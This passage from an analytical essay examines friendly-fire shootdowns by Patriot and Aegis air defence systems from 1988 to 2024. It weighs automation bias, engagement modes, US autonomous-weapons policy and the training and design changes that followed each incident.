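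The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the difference for the civilians was negligible. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets. A sensible supervisor should behave roughly this way, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' behaviour.

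A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. People who are good at a task need less help with it, and in the earlier study, people with better practice scores changed their minds less often. AI tools also became much more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not show that training made the difference.

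### What a student at a screen can show about a crew

These experiments show that competent people will follow an aid they know makes mistakes, even when a reliable instrument contradicts it. Over-reliance therefore does not require stupidity, indiscipline or a bad command culture. The airline pilots' results make it hard to dismiss this as a weakness of undergraduates with nothing at stake.

The size the effect would have in a Patriot shelter is harder to estimate. No participant believed a missile was about to hit them or had sat through most of an uneventful day. Students had no superior officer to obey. Fear might make a crew check more carefully or leave it less able to check, and these experiments cannot show which.

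Horowitz and Kahn's participants also differed from Patriot operators in committing to an answer before they saw the advice, and most of them stuck to it. A Patriot operator sees the label first, or at least has no opinion about the track until the symbol appears. Students in Skitka's experiment also received the aid's instruction before they responded, and they followed most of the wrong instructions. The two experiments measured different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but Skitka's setup is closer to Patriot's.

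The greatest difference between Skitka's experiment and the Tornado shootdown is that the students could check the automation against gauges that were always right. The Patriot crew had the system's label and an unanswered IFF challenge, which was one of the reasons for that label. The students ignored good evidence, so their results cannot show that a crew with hardly any evidence was biased.

Alberdi, who studied how people use computer aids in health care, makes the related objection that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe the cause of an error and lead to remedies that do not work. People often respond with more training or new procedures, but these do not address every cause. For example, someone may miss a problem because the aid has drawn their attention elsewhere, not because they trust it too much.

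In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving Patriot's software would reduce false labels, but it would probably also make crews less likely to notice the ones that remained.

### What each crew trusted

In each of the four shootdowns, a crew believed something false about an aircraft and fired, but the source of the false belief was different each time.

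| Shootdown | What the crew trusted | What the system showed | What could have corrected the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew members' reports of what the system showed | Correct data on the aircraft | Reading the data again |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | The missile label | A wrong label | Waiting for the flight path to change, or a link to the battalion |
| Navy F/A-18C, 2003 | The missile label, which two batteries reported | A wrong label | The track's speed data, or the E-3C's identification |
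| Navy F/A-18F, 2024 | The belief that IFF and Link 16 were working | "Unknown" | Asking the carrier whether its jets had landed |

Automation bias fits the F/A-18C incident best. The crews had a wrong label for the track, and nobody looked at its speed data before the missiles launched. This resembles the errors of commission in Skitka's experiment, except that an automatic launch may have given the command post less time than it thought it had.

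The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also acted on a wrong label, but could do little to check it. Their trust in the label mattered mainly because it gave them no reason to wait. A crew that knew Patriot sometimes mistook descending jets for anti-radiation missiles might have watched the track for a few more seconds.

The Gettysburg's crew trusted the equipment behind the display. They cannot have followed a wrong label, because no machine had classified the jets as missiles. The nearest match in the experiments is the error of omission, in which people rely on an aid to report something and it does not. But Skitka's students took the lack of a report to mean that they did not need to act, whereas the Gettysburg's crew took it as a reason to fire.

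The Vincennes does not fit this pattern at all. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good automated advice. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. That seems too strong, because Aegis had accurate data on the aircraft, which is not the same as advice that it was an airliner. The crew misreported the data rather than weighing and rejecting them, and the captain acted on what he heard. The crew were more like the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared than like people who distrust computers.

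Expectation is a more plausible explanation for all four cases than automation bias. The Vincennes's crew knew what had happened to the Stark. Intelligence officers had predicted missile attacks at Karbala, and the Gettysburg had been under attack from cruise missiles that same evening. Even the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was watching for missiles, though of a different kind. A crew's expectation is its own estimate of the base rate in the earlier calculation, and the Gettysburg's crew got that estimate badly wrong.

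Expectation does not explain every case either. After the F/A-18C loss, Alpha Battery and then Echo Battery also had reason to expect missiles and saw them on their screens, but both held fire. Alpha's crew had time to examine the track, and Echo's officers had stopped trusting the system.

Alpha's restraint suggests that time was the deciding factor, and Echo's suggests that it was trust. Both comparisons are imperfect, because fifteen missiles at once may have looked implausible to anyone and both stories come from Riggs's unnamed sources. Still, they are the closest the four cases come to a controlled test, and they count against any explanation based on expectation alone.

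Time pressure was real. The Royal Air Force's board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts the decision at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different stretches of the engagement. But in both Patriot cases, the wrong label helped create the pressure. A crew that thinks it is facing a missile believes it must fire at once, while a crew that sees an aircraft usually has time to watch. Time pressure and automation bias are therefore not really competing explanations of the 2003 incidents, because the false label led the crews to believe they faced a missile and also discouraged them from checking.

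Deference to rank is at most a partial explanation. The command post's order mattered at Karbala, but Alpha's crew also had orders and did not fire. On the Vincennes, the captain deferred to the lower-ranking sailors who read him the data. Deference to rank may help explain why nobody on the carrier insisted that the Gettysburg stop, but the published findings describe a failure to back each other up and do not specify whether people kept quiet because of the captain's seniority.

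A more plausible explanation is that crews defer to a source they assume is better. The command post at Karbala relied on its batteries, and the Truman's staff relied on the Gettysburg. In Skitka's study, pairs of students watching the same display made as many errors as students working alone, which suggests that this reliance can go wrong even when nobody is lazy or afraid.

These differences affect what a commander should tell a crew. More suspicion of the missile label might have saved the two aircraft in 2003. Advice to be more suspicious of the system could have done harm on the Vincennes, because the system's data were correct and the crew needed to look at them more closely. The Gettysburg's crew needed to know that their equipment was failing, and they would not have learned that by trusting automation more or less in general.

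## How much of the firing decision is left to people

A crew that doubts a track's classification can prevent a wrong shot only if it is able to intervene. Patriot and Aegis can both do anything from displaying a track to firing at it without a further order. Officers decide beforehand how much to leave to the computer, and the Army and the Navy have made that decision differently.

### Patriot's two engagement modes

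In semi-automatic mode an operator with doubts can wait, but in automatic mode the missile launches unless the operator halts the engagement, and after launch the operator has to abort the missile in flight. The Army's board thought the tactical director in the F/A-18C case should have stopped the engagement after launch, but the missiles reached Lieutenant White less than ten seconds after he reported seeing them.

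The Army's advice on which mode to use has changed several times. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using automatic mode, which was included partly because it might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Studies that Hawley had worked on supported this advice because the engagement software was "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

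By 2002, after the Scud engagements of 1991, the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the guidance, crews have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile.

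The modes Army crews may use now depend on the type of target. The Army's air and missile defence manual, which Brookings quotes, restricts crews to manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews may use either manual or automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but they typically use automatic.

Today's rule requiring human approval before firing on an aircraft protects the aircraft only if the system has classified it as one. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18C as a ballistic missile. Today's rule would therefore have placed both among the targets that crews typically engage automatically, without the human approval that might have caught the error.

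Permission from outside the battery is another check. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force held the authority to approve any Patriot shot, but that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask.

### Aegis and the rules a captain sets in advance

Aegis crews control automation through doctrine statements, which are conditional rules loaded into the combat system. Each statement describes a kind of track by features such as location, speed, course and IFF response, and specifies what the system will do when a track matches. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes them in his book *Army of None* (2018) as a way for a captain to put his intentions into the system before a fight. A ship can hold different sets of statements for different threats.

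Kahn and colleagues match the types of statement to Patriot's modes:

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | By hand, or in automatic identification mode | By hand, or under an identification statement |
| Sending IFF challenges | No separate setting listed | An IFF statement challenges tracks automatically within a set area |
| Removing false tracks, such as weather | No separate setting listed | A drop-track statement clears tracks that meet set criteria |
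| Picking out threats for a person to engage | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" statement |
| Firing unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" statement |

Suppose a captain expects sea-skimming missiles from a hostile coast. A hypothetical Auto-Special statement might cover any track that is within 15 miles of the ship, approaching from the coast, flying below 500 feet at more than 450 knots, and giving no valid IFF reply. The system would fire at such a track unless someone stopped it, and the crew would handle all other tracks. This rule would not apply to a friendly jet at 5,000 feet, even if its IFF reply never reached the ship, but only a valid reply would protect a friendly jet flying fast and low from the same direction.

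The captain has made a real decision, and no missile was on the way when he made it, so he has time to ask whether friendly aircraft will use that approach and to tell the air wing to avoid it. But he has to foresee the circumstances, and a statement that was safe in the afternoon may not be safe if the strike plan changes in the evening, as it did for the Gettysburg.

Scharre also describes a key-operated fire inhibit switch that blocks launches until someone in the combat information center turns it. The crew can use it to physically stop every shot, whichever statements are active. Patriot's standby setting served a similar purpose in 2003, but it failed at Karbala because taking the launchers out of standby released an engagement the system had already set up. An Aegis crew could in principle make the same mistake if it turned the key after forgetting that an Auto-Special statement was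 active.

An operator who switches Patriot to automatic hands control to the computer. Hawley and colleagues contrast this with what Sheridan calls shared control, in which the person and the computer handle different parts of a task at the same time. A narrow Aegis doctrine statement is closer to shared control. Patriot has also moved toward it, since the Army now requires manual mode for engaging aircraft but may use automatic mode for missiles.

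### Whether the Navy kept its commanders more engaged

Scharre argues that the Navy and the Army had different attitudes to similar machines. In his account, the Navy's Aegis officers used automation to carry out a commander's intentions and felt responsible for what it did, whereas the Army's Patriot crews of 2003 had surrendered their judgement to it.

Kahn and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and use the two services to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. The Army made automatic engagement the default, trained operators by rote and drew confidence from Patriot's use in the 1991 Gulf War. In an Aegis engagement, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify the track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In its training documents, the Navy makes the people on watch responsible and warns them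 that equipment fails.

This comparison would be more convincing if the equipment were the same. Kahn and colleagues consider the two systems' functions very similar, but Hawley calls Patriot's automatic feature "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic. If an Aegis captain can adjust the automation finely and a Patriot officer cannot, some of the difference in how involved they are may come from the systems' design rather than the service. The threats also differed, because Patriot crews in 2003 were there to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft do.

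The Navy evidence is also too late to show how the Vincennes crew had been trained. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and the manual may reflect what the Navy learned from the shootdown.

The Vincennes is a difficult case for the view that keeping operators engaged ensures safety. Sailors interpreted the track, reported it to one another and advised the captain, who gave the order himself. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the case and conclude that people the Navy has taught to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress. That is a fair qualification, but the crew's involvement also introduced the error, through spoken reports that were needed because people were doing the work.

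CSET published the report in November 2024. One night the next month, the Gettysburg's crew fired at two friendly jets, again on a person's order. The 1991 manual is relevant here because it warns that IFF equipment may be faulty. It advises sending as many air units as possible to a contact that does not reply. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

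There is no published evidence that the Gettysburg's crew used this manual, but the rule Eyer describes for a group under attack has the same effect. Under either one, a sailor who rightly doubts the IFF equipment may still have to treat a contact that doesn't reply as hostile. Teaching people to doubt their instruments helps only if the procedure gives them a way to act on that doubt other than firing.

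The Gettysburg incident also weakens the idea that Navy crews tend to trust people over machines. The sailors still made the final decision, but they based it on the belief that IFF and Link 16 were working, so a person can be in charge of the launch and still depend on automation earlier in the process.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding offers a rival explanation, tracing both the Vincennes and the Patriot losses to how the military buys and develops software. His other naval example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who had trained on older equipment. Hawley makes a very similar complaint about Patriot,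 so the Navy's attitude to automation cannot have been as distinctive as the Aegis comparison implies.

Nobody has published the figures needed to show which service's approach is safer: the number of engagements under each arrangement, the number of friendly aircraft in range and the number of attacks that got through. The evidence does support the narrower claim that the Navy left more of the firing decision to people. The Patriot crews mostly accepted an error made by the system, while both Navy crews reached the wrong conclusion themselves.

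### What a human veto is worth

A veto is useful if it stops enough wrong shots to make up for the right ones it also stops. In symbols:

wrong shots stopped × harm of hitting a friend > right shots stopped × harm of missing an attacker

The 2003 campaign had nine correct engagements and two wrong ones. Suppose more cautious crews had stopped one of the wrong shots. If a missed missile does as much harm as a lost aircraft, that caution would have been worthwhile as long as it stopped fewer than one in nine correct shots. If a missed missile does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to one in 90. A commander who fears chemical warheads may therefore reasonably reject a veto on firing that the pilots overhead would consider sensible.

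A veto depends on the crew being able to tell a wrong shot from a right one, and Hawley doubts that most crews can. After 35 years of work on Patriot, he believes that people are very bad at monitoring automated systems. After hours of nothing happening, they have to work out almost at once what the machine has got wrong, which takes more expertise than the manual job did.

Air defence units have long had to keep "positive human control" over their weapons. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the phrase, and that it had little effect on how the Army built or ran Patriot. Officials were satisfied if there was a "warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He says he no longer knows what training would be adequate for the job, and that it is unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of such a system.

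Hawley's own examples partly answer his argument. He accepts that air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers run dangerous operations with very few failures. Their crews do this by staying wary, noticing small problems and dealing with them early. Alpha Battery's crew did something similar in 2003, when it examined a false missile track and held fire despite its orders. The Army had not prepared its crews well before the war, so their failures are not evidence of how well people with years at the console could supervise Patriot.

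But Hawley could fairly respond that most units cannot meet this standard. He notes that several of these reliable organisations had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their parent services. Army personnel practices still moved Patriot operators on before they became proficient. His argument holds on this point, because a policy that relies on expert supervision can work only as well as the supply of experts allows.

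In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that operators have meaningful control over a decision to fire only if they understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation outside, and are able to question the machine's choice. In their view, decades of automation in air defence have eroded all three, leaving operators with a largely nominal role. Because governments regard such systems as normal and acceptable, this reduced role also sets an unspoken standard for newer weapons.

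The F/A-18C shootdown is good evidence for the worry that human approval adds little to the firing decision. Several accounts describe the launch as automatic, but according to a 2019 CNA report quoted by Brookings, the operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If experts cannot agree whether a person approved the shot, the approval cannot have contributed much. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* raises the same worry, and its title seems apt here.

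Bode and Watts's description fits the Navy cases less well. On the Gettysburg, the crew decided what the jets were, the captain decided to fire, and other officers could have overruled him. The decision fails their test because the captain lacked an accurate picture of the situation, not because a machine had made it for him. Their conditions describe a well-informed decision. People can make badly informed decisions without automation, so removing it would not be enough to meet the conditions.

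Defenders of automation begin with the shortage of time. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005, soon after the fratricides, that air defence had become too demanding "to consider any other approach". Both the interceptor and its target move extremely fast, and every human step adds delay. Suppose a crew has two minutes to approve shots and needs 20 seconds to check each track, so it can check six missiles. If 24 arrive together, it has five seconds for each, and a crew that still takes 20 seconds per track will let 18 through.

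Hawley also supports near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, a raid with more missiles than the crew can handle. He warns that operators who trust the automation too little can cause disaster too.

Defenders of the automation also argue that people are not a reliable safeguard. Sailors misidentified an airliner in 1988 and two of their own jets in 2024, and in 2003 an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that he took for an Iraqi one. Even the essay *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), which argues for human judgement, begins with soldiers in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 rather than with a machine. A fair assessment has to compare the automation with real crews, who are tired and frightened and may have bad information.

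The argument about lack of time is strong for a heavy missile raid, but the raids that Patriot units expected in 2003 never came. A human check matters less when a raid is crowded or the warning is short, and a missile label is also more likely to be right in those cases. The label is less trustworthy in quiet periods, when the crew also has more time to question it. These differences favour switching modes to suit the situation, although the Karbala shootdown shows that switching is dangerous when an officer loses track of which mode is active.

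Sometimes a crew can also gain time to decide by accepting more risk to its equipment. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 CNA report, calls this "tactical patience" and proposes it for autonomous systems, which can wait or move closer because no one dies if they are lost. The idea only partly fits Patriot. Its launchers and radar are unmanned, but three soldiers sit in the shelter nearby, and a battery that loses its radar can no longer protect anyone else.

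Automation helps prevent human misidentification only where the machine has better information than the crew, as it did on the Vincennes. An automatic rule on the Gettysburg would have used the same faulty IFF data as the sailors, and it could not have phoned the carrier to ask whether the jets had landed.

### What US policy requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 (Department of Defense, 2023). Its central requirement is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force.

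DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definitions, which classify weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input once someone has activated it. Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised ones, which a person can override. Patriot in semi-automatic mode and Aegis under an Auto SM statement seem to be semi-autonomous, while Patriot's automatic mode and Auto-Special are operator-supervised.

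The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot and Aegis have traditionally done this work, so the policy makes the shortage of time a reason for less senior review. The exemption fits a battery guarding an air base better than one covering an army on the move, as at Karbala. Exempt systems must still meet the requirements for human judgement and testing.

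That requirement concerns what the design allows. Patriot allowed the crew to refuse to fire in the Tornado case, but they had little evidence for refusing. The directive also requires realistic testing and, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), appropriate care by those who use the weapons. Still, "appropriate levels" is open to the same problem that Hawley found with "positive human control". The phrase has to cover both a homing missile and a missile-defence battery, and a programme office can satisfy it on paper with a button that operators don't have time to use.

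Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) says the Pentagon takes the subject seriously but calls its directive inadequate for the ethical, legal and security risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certification before the government awards a contract, arguing that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Patriot's history supports this, since crews spent decades working around an automatic mode designed for a different war.

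On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the order as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the danger to American and allied forces. He was concerned about any change that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile approved a defence bill that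 stresses human judgement and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The Pentagon's reassurances about human control have been imprecise. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". In Hawley's terms, a person in the loop makes all or most of the decisions, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. The directive permits the second arrangement, and Patriot crews have used it in combat since 1991. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse such terms, and recommends tightening the definitions without replacing the policy.

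The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early October there was no public report of a new directive, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. CSIS wants the update to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would be a substantial change for air defence, because the policy would cover not only the launch decision but also the labels and identity data that crews use to make it.

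## What the reviews recommended and what was done

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons sets general terms for every service. The reviews that followed the shootdowns recommended specific changes, including an altitude reading on a screen and a different kind of training, and senior commanders accepted most of them. It is hard to tell whether the changes worked, because services rarely shoot down friendly aircraft and can go years without doing so by luck alone.

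Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties in 2003, or one in every 20,500. If nothing at all had improved since, the chance of getting through the next n sorties without a loss would be

chance of no loss = (1 − 1/20,500)^n

This falls to 5 per cent, a common threshold for statistical significance, only when n reaches about 61,000. The Army would need a clean record over one and a half campaigns of the same size, with its batteries just as exposed to friendly traffic, before it could conclude from the record alone that its crews had improved.

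Hawley writes that after the F/A-18C loss in the 2003 campaign, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not launch again in that war, and Hawley calls it lucky that no more Iraqi missiles came. The restriction was the quickest of the remedies and protected pilots, but it gave up much of the defence that the batteries were there to provide.

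### Displays on Aegis ships

In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Rogers of the Vincennes decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, a sailor in the combat information center reported that the aircraft was descending. It never descended before the missiles hit it, and the figures in front of both the sailor and the officer who passed the report to the captain would have shown a climb. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), found no equipment fault that had contributed to the shootdown.

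Rogers watched the large screens, which could not show a track's altitude in real time. He did not normally use the small readout at his own position, because he thought his operators were better trained to read theirs. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reassess the design so that the large screens could show altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had visited a mock-up of Aegis, also suggested a plain indication of whether a track was ascending or descending. He wanted designers to separate the crucial facts from everything else, so that a captain would not have to keep looking from one display to another.

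The commanders disagreed about how much this would have helped Flight 655. Crowe doubted that the altitude report was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, the display he asked for would probably not have saved the flight, though it might save another aircraft.

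Fogarty's other main design proposal dealt with an earlier error. When the operator on the Vincennes challenged an aircraft by IFF, he selected its track, and his set read replies from around a particular distance, called the gate. The gate did not move with the track. He selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield, and left the gate there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. A reply from a military aircraft, probably one on the ground, then seemed to come from the airliner. Fogarty asked the Navy to find the best way of making the gate follow the selected track.

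A gate that follows the track looks like the better of the two fixes because it prevents the wrong match whether or not anyone is paying attention. An altitude figure on a large screen helps only if someone looks at it under pressure. The moving gate would also have removed the false evidence before the crew concluded that an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking them.

Crowe proposed that one of the two officers running the anti-air team confirm or reject any important report, such as a change of altitude, that arrives as the captain is about to fire. This needed no new equipment. On the Vincennes, the officer would only have had to look once at a console. After the Gettysburg shootdown 36 years later, a senior Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the cruiser had lacked forceful backup, a similar kind of check. Whatever the Navy did with Crowe's advice aboard the Vincennes, such checks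 had not become a dependable habit across the fleet.

Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, approved the recommendations, as modified by his commanders, and passed them to the Navy for action. Fogarty had also asked for research into how stress affects the crews of such ships, and Crist wanted battle simulations that measured how people performed at peak load. The Navy pursued these questions in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which developed a prototype display to support a captain's decisions. The Pentagon's recent findings on Aegis consoles, from tests in 2025, concern the more basic issue of whether the consoles keep working.

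### Giving Patriot's operators more control

Patriot's reviewers faced a different problem, because its crews had done too little checking of their own. The Defense Science Board judged that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a campaign with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. Hawley quotes an extract from the board's classified report in which the board calls this a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. The Army Research Laboratory had given General Vane much the same advice a month earlier.

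One of the Army's changes, a feature called Weapon Safe, bears directly on the F/A-18C loss. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley describes how it replaced the standby setting that had failed at Karbala. When it is on, Patriot cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. Hawley calls it a step back from fully automated engagement.

Weapon Safe would probably have prevented an automatic launch on 2 April 2003. But it would not have shown that the track's label was wrong, and an operator who trusts the label will consent to the launch. Its main benefit is that it gives a crew time to check a track's speed and height, which helps only if the crew has learned to check them. It also has no effect when it is off, and Army crews still typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode.

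The larger effort was Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software package the Army developed to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The Army expanded the operational test of PDB-6 to include a new way of commanding a battalion. A Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post would, if it worked well, take over the decision to fire from the small crews in the existing shelters. Hawley compares the center to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. He thinks the air defence branch was implicitly admitting that two people in a van could no longer do the job.

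The new centre had to give its crew a better understanding of what was in the sky in time to act on it. The comparison with Aegis shows why neither the better understanding nor the speed was certain. A larger team can catch more errors, but its spoken reports take time and can be wrong, as they were on the Vincennes.

Preparation for the test ran from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and alarmed Hawley's team, which was there to evaluate human performance. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not perform as well as they were supposed to. During the test, fratricides like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrong correlations and lost network connections.

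These bad results do not show that the new design failed. Poorly trained crews can make good software look bad, and Hawley warned that inadequate training undermined the test. But some of the trouble is hard to blame on the crews, because Patriot's computers do most of the correlating and training cannot fix a broken data link. The test therefore gave the Army good reason to think that at least part of the 2003 problem was still in the equipment.

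The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley writes that the request to release the software to units still contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly ignored the human problems. His team had been pressing for better training for two years, so he was not a neutral observer, but the evaluation centre had not been campaigning for this and reached a similar view.

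He gives one administrative reason why such warnings had so little effect. When the Army planned its tests, it classed soldiers' performance as a support matter, like maintenance, rather than as part of the system's performance. Under that classification, a Patriot battery whose crew keeps shooting at friendly aircraft can still count as a working system with a training problem.

### Building expertise in Patriot crews

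The Army's board of inquiry had asked the service to "re-look the level of expertise required to operate such a lethal system". The laboratory took "expertise" to mean the ability to think through situations that no drill covers. More hours of the same drills would make crews faster at them but would not teach this ability.

Hawley and colleagues distinguished two kinds of expertise. Routine expertise is the ability to do the job well when everything works as it should. To develop it, they wanted the Army to analyse what the job requires, set clear performance standards, use qualified instructors and give crews proper feedback after each exercise. Adaptive expertise, which builds on routine expertise, is the ability to cope when the automation is wrong or the situation is confusing. The Defense Science Board asked for training in adaptive expertise too, with confusing scenarios that contained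 "unbriefed surprises".

Surprise is important because operators have to learn to notice a false missile track, which is what crews failed to do in 2003. If an instructor announces an exercise on false tracks, the crew practises only the steps for rejecting one. A crew can learn to notice them only from exercises in which most missile labels are right and it does not know which one is wrong.

The laboratory worked with the Army's air defence school to build a demonstration of how such training might work. It used stand-alone training equipment, new teaching modules and experienced soldiers as instructors. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit trained through deliberate practice, working repeatedly on difficult parts of the job and getting feedback each time. Hawley reported that the training performed well and was well received, but he published no figures with that account, and his team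 was judging its own design.

Afterwards the Army let units acquire the equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Equipment is easier to adopt because a commander can order a simulator and show it as evidence of progress, whereas a new method requires changes to courses, instructors and timetables.

The testers, meanwhile, kept finding the same gap. In 2011 Hawley quoted J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing, on the most recent Patriot trial. Gilmore said that the system's growing complexity required expertise "that exceeds the current Army training standard", almost exactly what the Army Evaluation Center had concluded about PDB-6. In 2017 Hawley went back over what had lasted:

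| Change | State of the change in 2017, according to Hawley |
|---|---|
| Accepting that Patriot can be wrong | The Army had accepted it, perhaps the most important change |
| More oversight before a launch | The Army had altered the chain of decisions to provide it |
| Practice with incidents like those of 2003 | Now part of training |
| Teaching operators to query a label | Now part of training |
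| Longer training | No substantial increase for individuals or units |
| New training methods and objectives | Recommended, but the Army had mostly added to old courses |
| Keeping operators in the job | Soldiers still moved on before becoming proficient |

The change in the fourth row is the one most likely to have saved Lieutenant White, because nobody looked at the speed data before the missiles launched. It would have helped the Tornado's crew less, because there was much less to check in their aircraft's track.

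The last row limits the value of the others. If soldiers need three years at the console to become competent and the Army moves them after two, no battery ever has a competent operator, however good the course is. Better teaching would solve this only if it cut the three years to well under two. Hawley says competence actually takes several years of full-time work, so keeping soldiers in post longer is probably more realistic, but the Army would have to change how it manages careers as well as how it trains air defenders.

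Hawley also reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still happened when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. This is the closest thing to evidence on whether the changes worked, and it is discouraging. He gives no rates, so the mistakes may have become less common, but operators who do well only when an exercise follows its script have not gained what the board of inquiry asked for.

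### Identifying friends and airliners

The Defense Science Board's bluntest criticism was of IFF. It said Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. It recommended that the Pentagon find and fix the fault and add other protection, such as safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

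The request for a second layer makes sense because a single missing reply was enough to lose the Tornado, and even rare failures add up. If there were two million observations of friendly aircraft, in line with the board's estimate, and one reply in every 10,000 was missing, crews would have faced 200 friendly tracks that did not answer. Equipment ten times as reliable would still have left 20.

A safe return corridor is a route on which air defence crews expect to see friendly aircraft, so it can protect a pilot whose transponder has failed. Planners have to allow for where the batteries are, which they had not done for the Tornado's return route. A corridor also helps much less once the software has labelled a track as a missile. Crowe had pointed out in 1988 that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in an air corridor if it confused his target. Corridors therefore work best where commanders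 can change them often and get the changes to every battery, and an isolated battery like the one that shot down the Tornado is the hardest to reach.

The services' longer-term response was to replace Mode 4 with Mode 5, a newer encrypted form. The Defense Science Board heard a briefing on Mode 5's development and performance in February 2004. The Super Hornets that the Gettysburg fired on had Mode 5 but still appeared as "unknown". This doesn't show that Mode 5 is no better than Mode 4, because an aircraft's signal has to pass through the ship's receivers and software before a sailor sees it, and a stronger code doesn't stop the ship's computers from losing a reply.

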